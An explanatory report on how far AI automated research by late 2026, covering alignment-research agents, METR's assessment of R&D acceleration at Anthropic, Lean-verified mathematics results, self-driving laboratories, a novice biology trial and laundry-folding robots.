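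Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other. On the invented scale above, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

This comes close to an unassisted project. People picked the problem, which is allowed because an unassisted project begins with a research question. But people also wrote the scoring rubric, which gave the agents a number to increase, much as in the training-code task. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. A method that closes the gap in a small experiment but not in a large one is a useful lead, but it doesn't yet answer the question.

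The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, takes on more of the research process. Its first version, in 2024, started from human-written code for a particular research area. It came up with ideas, ran experiments, wrote a paper for about $15 and graded it with an automated reviewer. The second version, in 2025, didn't need the starting code and explored many variations of an experiment in a branching search. Sakana AI sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as planned.

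The AI Scientist's workshop paper has a fair claim to be an unassisted project, though a modest one. It reported that a proposed training technique hadn't worked. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and people had picked the three submitted papers from a larger batch. Discarding failures is fair in research, but someone had to recognise the best papers. In 2026 *Nature* published the team's own paper about the system, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. Its reviewers were assessing human researchers' account of the AI Scientist, so their approval is little evidence of whether the AI Scientist's own papers are good.

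A harder test is to give agents a question that specialists are already working on and let the specialists judge the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. The researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

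Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate. Authors may also judge an answer that competes with their own harshly, and newer models have come out since. Still, this is the most relevant of the three tests, because nobody had reduced the question to a score beforehand. The agents could do the engineering but did not produce research that the people who knew the question best would accept.

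AI systems can now do directed AI research. They have also produced a few borderline cases of unassisted projects, mostly where people supplied a way to score the results or the standard for acceptance was low. Full research automation would require the top rating on nearly all of the work, and Anthropic found no part of the work that earned it.

### Has AI research sped up?

AI could speed up research a great deal without completing a single project alone. A researcher who gets code in an hour instead of three days can try more ideas. It is hard to establish whether this makes AI models improve faster, and the published evidence changed considerably in autumn 2026.

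The simplest approach is to ask the staff. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, in informal polls on Slack, employees using the best internal model put it at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

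METR regarded the October polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even if everyone's answer were accurate, a company whose researchers work 12 times faster wouldn't progress 12 times faster. The parts of the process that AI hasn't sped up hold back the rest, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then:

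overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI did 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would go only about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time, the process would go only 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic already has this kind of bottleneck, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. The calculation leaves out computing power, which also limits how many experiments a company can run.

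Until November, the best evidence indicated that AI had not doubled the pace of research. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability document that accompanied the model, again reported no sustained doubling. The blogger thezvi gives the card's estimate of the speedup as at least 1.5 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

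Ramez Naam was more sceptical about OpenAI. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read the company's chart of agents' success on its own research tasks as flat, whereas OpenAI says success rates have generally risen. Even if they have, agents can get steadily better at their tasks without the company's overall progress speeding up. OpenAI concedes that the pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as agent use, and that as agents take over some tasks, those hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

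METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, made the evidence for acceleration much stronger. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR estimated overall that the rate had about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

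The estimated pace of progress depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Based on public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump at Mythos. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

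METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI, though with a great deal of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. If the 80% estimate is right, AI accounts for nearly ten months of the extra year's worth of progress Anthropic now makes each year. Most of that comes from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

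METR gives two good reasons for caution about the doubling. The index is made up of tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on such tasks, so the index may exaggerate the real gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. However, the doubling could understate future progress if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

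Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that explaining the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. He also wrote that METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

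METR is a more credible source than Anthropic, but it isn't entirely separate from the industry. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of faster progress. Still, not all of METR's conclusions favored the company. It found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

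Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two, so the published numbers don't establish whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

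## Mathematics, where research needs no hands

Much of the argument over AI research is about whether anyone outside the companies can check the results. In mathematics, a computer can often check them, and the research needs no laboratory. Mathematics therefore shows how far automation can go when neither checking nor laboratory work holds it back. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

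### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier results or from a few axioms.

Take the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean, the claim and a proof look like this:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
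  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The top line states the claim. The next line factorises the expression into (x − 1)²(x + 1), and "ring" makes Lean confirm the algebra. The last two lines substitute the factors and finish the argument. A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, so their product isn't negative either. If the second line used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, Lean would report an error there, because that multiplies out to x³ + x² − x − 1.

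When Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, rejects a proof, an AI agent can read the error, change the line and try again as often as its budget allows. Human experts may need months or years to review a major proof. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely contains bugs, but it expects Lean to accept a false proof only very rarely.

Few mathematicians used to write formal proofs because the work was, until very recently, "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI systems now do much of it, but it can still be an enormous job. When an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The written proof cited a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain, so the Lean version had to prove that theorem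 too.

Lean does not check whether the formal claim is the one mathematicians had in mind. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on a problem about the density of sets of whole numbers. "Density" has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

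A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying English proof is valid. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of the claim above, based on the wrong factors, and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT corrected the factors, and Lean accepted the result.

People also have to judge whether a theorem matters. Many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Epoch AI designed its test to find out what AI could do with the important ones.

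### The Erdős test

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website. In August 2026 he went through the 652 that were still open and chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. He thought a human solution to any one of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom admit this was a very personal choice.

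Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checked that it had proved exactly the stated claim with no extra assumptions, which prevented it from redefining a term to make the claim trivial.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

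| Problem | What it concerns | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable but need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
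| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, no two subsets have the same sum. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property and a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction if n is large enough.

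Astra also solved this problem, problem 1, in the official run, but Epoch AI later excluded the solution because it cost more than $300. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had metered the run at another model's rates and mistakenly given Astra nearly twice the intended budget. This error makes the failures more informative, since Astra spent $545 to $572 on each of them.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Repeated attempts helped with problems 548 and 571, but another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Astra could reliably solve a few of these problems but couldn't solve most of them, at least with this setup and these budgets.

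Even two out of 68 is valuable, because Lean discards the failures automatically. The score was soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's running list of results, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

### Why known answers are easier

Astra did far better on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems that mathematicians have already solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run in which GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved six of 48. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. That calls for some caution, but a score this high presumably also required solving nearly all the problems OpenAI couldn't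 access.

Much of the gap between 97.6% and 3% probably comes from the problems themselves. A solved problem is certain to have a solution that existing methods can reach, but an open one may need a new idea, and Bloom deliberately picked problems that remained open despite a great deal of effort. The Erdős test also requires a complete proof in Lean, while a Tier 4 problem usually has a final answer, such as a number. A model could therefore find the right argument for an Erdős problem but use up its budget before formalizing it.

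First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, falls between the two. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, and four AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary language. Expert referees passed at least one proof for seven of the ten problems. AI systems can therefore write research-level proofs when a short one exists, which suggests that the gap is due more to the difficulty of open problems than to the need to write a proof. Ten problems are too few to measure how much more.

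### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, a week after Epoch AI announced its results, OpenAI claimed a much bigger one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each.

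According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found a proof 88 hours after the effort began. Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

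The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them qualifies. OpenAI's proof settles the two that allow an outside force and leaves open the two that don't, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* says are what most people mean by the problem. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

Later scrutiny has supported the theorem more than the written paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found different arguments in the two. In one lemma, for example, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five, a weaker result. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, though they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded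 that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

People gave the agents a lot of help. OpenAI's staff started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. When a smaller group of agents settled a related question about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. The staff also used a coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

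Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the problem themselves. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

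### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

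About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers and acknowledges that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the errors.

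Mathematicians haven't had time to read all 722 manuscripts carefully, so the fact that only three have been withdrawn is not yet good evidence of a low error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings.

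Experts also struggle to read some of the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, according to Infobae. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Others were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, thought the release began a new era and mattered more than the Navier–Stokes result.

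### Proofs that nobody has read

By November the most important results relied almost entirely on Lean. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the first half of another Millennium problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in particle physics. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean statement matched that half of the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

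Ten days later, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed and dates from 1859. He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day using several proof checkers. Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, but as of 22 November nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

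These results are strong evidence of what AI can contribute, but AI didn't produce all of them unassisted. A mathematician working with a model produced the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's staff steered the Navier–Stokes agents. Many of the 722 manuscripts may count as unassisted, since most came from one fixed procedure. That is hard to confirm because OpenAI hasn't published the prompts and experts haven't yet assessed most of the results.

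The Erdős solutions have the best claim to being unassisted research. Bloom chose the questions, Astra answered them without help, and Lean confirmed the answers. Bloom has since worked through the ideas and is confident that the proofs are correct, although he says mathematicians haven't properly digested them. If accepting a result means agreeing that it is true and worth having, Astra has completed unassisted projects in mathematics, and the evidence for this is clearer than any from AI research.

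Full research automation would also require AI to find good questions and explain its answers well enough for others to build on them. Adamczewski and Bloom say that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. AI may already be finding some questions itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's release were too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of, and they suspected that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this.

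In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. People were evidently still doing most of the work, though some authors may not disclose their use of AI, and the figures predate the autumn's results.

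## Laboratory science, where research needs hands

Much of biology and chemistry can't be done on a computer. Someone has to grow cells, mix chemicals and run samples through instruments, in what scientists call a wet lab. AI systems that can settle an Erdős problem still can't do most of this work, for some of the same reasons that robots struggle to wash dishes. But a laboratory has two advantages over a home. Its owners can rebuild it around machines, and it already employs skilled people who could carry out an AI system's instructions.

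### One experiment, step by step

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the lysate, the liquid that contains their protein-making machinery. They then add DNA, which specifies the protein, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure a mixture's brightness to estimate how much protein it has made.

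*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes the procedure in enough detail to show who or what did each step. In the table, "scripted" means that a machine or program repeats a fixed sequence. "Adaptive handling" means physical work in which a person adjusts to what they see and feel.

| Step | Kind of work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
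| Choose recipes for the next batch | Thinking | GPT-5, an OpenAI language model |
| Check that the laboratory can run them | Scripted | Software |
| Write the programs that control the instruments | Thinking | Ginkgo staff |
| Grow bacteria and make the lysate | Adaptive handling, with some scripted steps | People using laboratory machines |
| Prepare the ingredients and load them | Adaptive handling | People |
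| Dispense, mix and incubate | Scripted | Robots |
| Measure the glow | Scripted | An automated plate reader |
| Interpret the results and form new hypotheses | Thinking | GPT-5 |
| Fix ingredients that dispense unevenly | Thinking and adaptive handling | People, after GPT-5 pointed out the uneven results |
| Retest the best recipes in tubes | Adaptive handling | People |

### How a self-driving laboratory works

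The middle of that procedure is a self-driving laboratory. A model proposes a batch of experiments, fixed automation runs them, instruments measure the results, and the model uses the data to plan the next batch. The experiments took place on plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, and each plate held four tests of each of 78 recipes. Robot arms and a track carried the plates between instruments, which is much easier than carrying crockery because these lab plates all have a standard shape.

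GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes in six rounds over six months. Only two plates had fundamental design errors. In one, a unit conversion mistake filled the wells with glucose and ribose and left out the other ingredients GPT-5 was supposed to choose, so the wells made no protein.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best previously published recipe, which cost $698 a gram. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 wasn't responsible for all of this improvement.

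The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

- earlier recipe: $1,676 ÷ 2.4 grams = $698
- earlier cost with the new yield: $1,676 ÷ 3.04 grams = $551
- new recipe: about $1,283 ÷ 3.04 grams = $422

The higher yield therefore accounts for roughly half of the saving, and a cheaper mixture for the rest. The mixture was cheaper mainly because it contained less lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. According to the paper's methods, nearly all the reactions used the same amounts of both, so people, not GPT-5, appear to have set them. GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that would yield more protein from less lysate.

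People also contributed to the higher yield. After the first three rounds, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA design and improved the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record. Performance then jumped, but nobody can tell how much each change helped because so much changed at once. GPT-5 deserves some credit for ideas, since it had suggested several of the ingredients used to set the earlier record before it saw that paper.

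Staff got the $422 figure by testing the winning recipe by hand in tubes. In the robots' plates, the same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. The recipe may also work less well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried another of their top recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up on a standard gel test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to handle the reagents and oversee improvements to the protocol. The project was a large, successful piece of directed research with a measurable goal that people chose.

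### The A-Lab dispute

A self-driving laboratory can also produce a lot of output without discovering anything, if its analysis of the results is wrong. Measuring a green glow against samples of known concentration is fairly easy. Identifying a new material is harder, as work at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, showed.

The University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic materials. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Chemists and materials scientists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the products and concluded in *PRX Energy* in 2024 that none was a new material.

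The critics disputed how the A-Lab identified what it had made. It measured how each powder scattered X-rays, and software compared the pattern with the one expected from the predicted structure. They considered this automated analysis unreliable. The predictions also gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but different elements can share positions in real materials. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

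More robots would not have solved this problem, because the same software would have misidentified the extra powders they made. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab as a test case for the field's current limits. The laboratory is still running, and an AI agent now interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments.

### What fixed automation can't do

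Fixed automation works as long as nothing unexpected happens. A stuck cap or a misplaced tube can stop it, according to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026). Scientists also use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, of which manufacturers have automated only a few hundred. Michelle Lee, founder of the robotics company Medra, says an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000, though the difference is mostly software.

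Medra therefore uses general-purpose robot arms to operate ordinary instruments. Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab* describes Medra's 38,000-square-foot laboratory in San Francisco, where the arms have cameras near their grippers. Standard automation equipment can work with only about 5% of the instruments on a scientist's bench, while Medra claimed in September 2025 that its system could automate up to 70% of them. That figure covers which instruments the robots can use, not how often they succeed. When the laboratory opened, Lee was particularly proud of a robot that could easily open and close a glass door.

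Operating the instruments is only part of the work. Medra quotes Lee as saying that developing an assay, a procedure for measuring something, often takes months of experiments and refinement. The company now also offers an AI system for designing and refining experiments.

Some laboratory work requires far more dexterity than opening a door. Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student in neuroscience at Harvard, implants tiny lenses in the brains of mice. Before surgery, she fits the anaesthetised animal's head into a metal frame, which can take a beginner half an hour. She then finds the right part of the brain using landmarks on the skull that differ from mouse to mouse, and she struggles to explain to students how she does it.

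Lee, the head of Medra, which sells laboratory robots, told Nautilus that the company would switch to humanoid robots in three years. Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg called the plan "science fiction" and said that researchers were "not even close" to replicating human dexterity. Lee then said that full human dexterity was more like five to ten years away, so he too expects some laboratory work to need human hands for years.

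### Novices with a chatbot

People could do the handling while an AI system tells them what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this arrangement in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of whether language models make potentially dangerous laboratory skills easier to learn. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with harmless materials and no technical instruction from staff. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025.

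The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Although the models had done well on written biology tests, they didn't help more novices finish. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work to learn many of the skills.

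However, the results for individual tasks don't entirely support the idea that manual skill was the main obstacle. Growing cells requires careful sterile technique and the ability to see whether the cells look healthy, yet 69% of novices with language models and 55% of those without them succeeded, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than one in five people in either group managed to assemble DNA. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for this task, a failure of knowledge or reasoning that newer models may well have reduced.

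With only nine completions, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval puts the language-model group's completion rate between about a quarter and 2.6 times the internet group's. People with language models got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A trained technician might have caught the models' mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about what AI could do with skilled hands.

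### Anthropic's disputed enzyme

Anthropic's biologists have the necessary skills, and in September 2026 the company announced a discovery that it credited largely to Claude. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they picked out 3,500, which were then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The search took 21 hours, and Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

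The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Nobody has established what the new system does or shown that it can edit genes. Claude's agents searched the databases and formed hypotheses, while Anthropic's scientists set the initial direction and did the laboratory experiments.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group hadn't published the work, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts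 and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports Mestre saying that his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found. If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found a pattern that specialists had also considered important, which would be impressive even though they had found it first. If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude deserves much less credit for the reasoning. AI did not do the bench work in either case, and some of the data came from an earlier experiment.

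### Does it count if people are the hands?

Laboratories can remove people from the bench by redesigning the experiment, much as the dishwasher replaced hands with jets of water. Ginkgo's plates and dispensers do this for small liquid samples. The approach works best when scientists want to run thousands of similar experiments, enough to justify setting up the machines. The redesign can also change the result, as the low yields in Ginkgo's plates show. Anthropic is studying how far this approach can go in its own biology laboratory near San Francisco, where, according to The Insider, it is testing whether AI can control laboratory robots with minimal human involvement.

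The alternative is to have people keep doing the physical work. This is far more useful in research than in housework, because the purpose of a household robot is to spare people the work, while a company that wants a new drug doesn't much mind who does the lab work. Protein design already works this way to some extent. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed small proteins meant to attach to particular targets, and laboratory tests found that its designs worked for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026).

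Amdahl's law still limits how much faster such research can go. If bench work takes 70% of a project's time, making all the planning and analysis instantaneous would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast.

Work of this kind can count as directed research but not as an unassisted project, because people help along the way. One could reasonably make an exception for technicians who only follow written instructions, since a senior scientist who hasn't touched a pipette in years still gets credit for the laboratory's discoveries. That exception wouldn't cover Ginkgo's staff, who used scientific judgement to work out which solutions were dispensing badly, change the DNA and improve the lysate.

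Full research automation can't allow even the exception, because technicians' work is part of a field's research. In fields that depend on procedures like mouse surgery, full automation would require either new experiments that avoid those procedures or robots with near-human dexterity. A robot that could fit a mouse's head into Chahyadinata's frame would probably have the dexterity to load a dishwasher, although it might still fail in a kitchen it had never seen.

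## Robots folding laundry

Folding is one of the harder jobs a household robot could start with, because a T-shirt changes shape as it is handled. Robotics companies have worked on folding more than any other part of the laundry, so there are results to examine, though nearly all of them come from the companies themselves.

### Why cloth is hard

A robot that has found the rim of a plate can work out where the rest is because plates keep their shape, but it can't do this with cloth. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that a towel has no fixed geometry to memorise and no single correct place to grip.

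The edges of cloth can also be hard to find. A robot usually needs a corner or an edge to start a fold, but the corner may be underneath, and a wrinkle can look like an edge. *Cloth Region Segmentation for Robust Grasp Selection* describes a neural network designed to distinguish real edges and corners from wrinkles and folds. Clothes are harder to fold than towels. A shirt may be inside out, or trousers may be twisted around something else in the basket, as the robotics lecturer Wai-keung Fung points out (Fung, in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*).

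Finally, cloth changes shape whenever the robot handles it. Lifting one corner of a T-shirt moves the rest, so a plan made a second ago may no longer work.

Folding has some advantages as a first chore. *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, cites the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who notes that dropping a shirt usually does no damage, unlike dropping a wine glass. The robot can also stay in one place while a person brings it the clothes.

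### From a Berkeley towel to bankrupt appliances

In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got a general-purpose two-armed robot to pick up a crumpled towel from a table and fold it. Their paper, *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010), describes a way to find a cloth's corners from its geometry alone, regardless of colour or pattern. The robot held the towel up and turned it so that cameras could see it from several angles, and software searched the images for corners. This process took time. It also would not work on a sweater, for example, because finding corners doesn't locate the shoulders.

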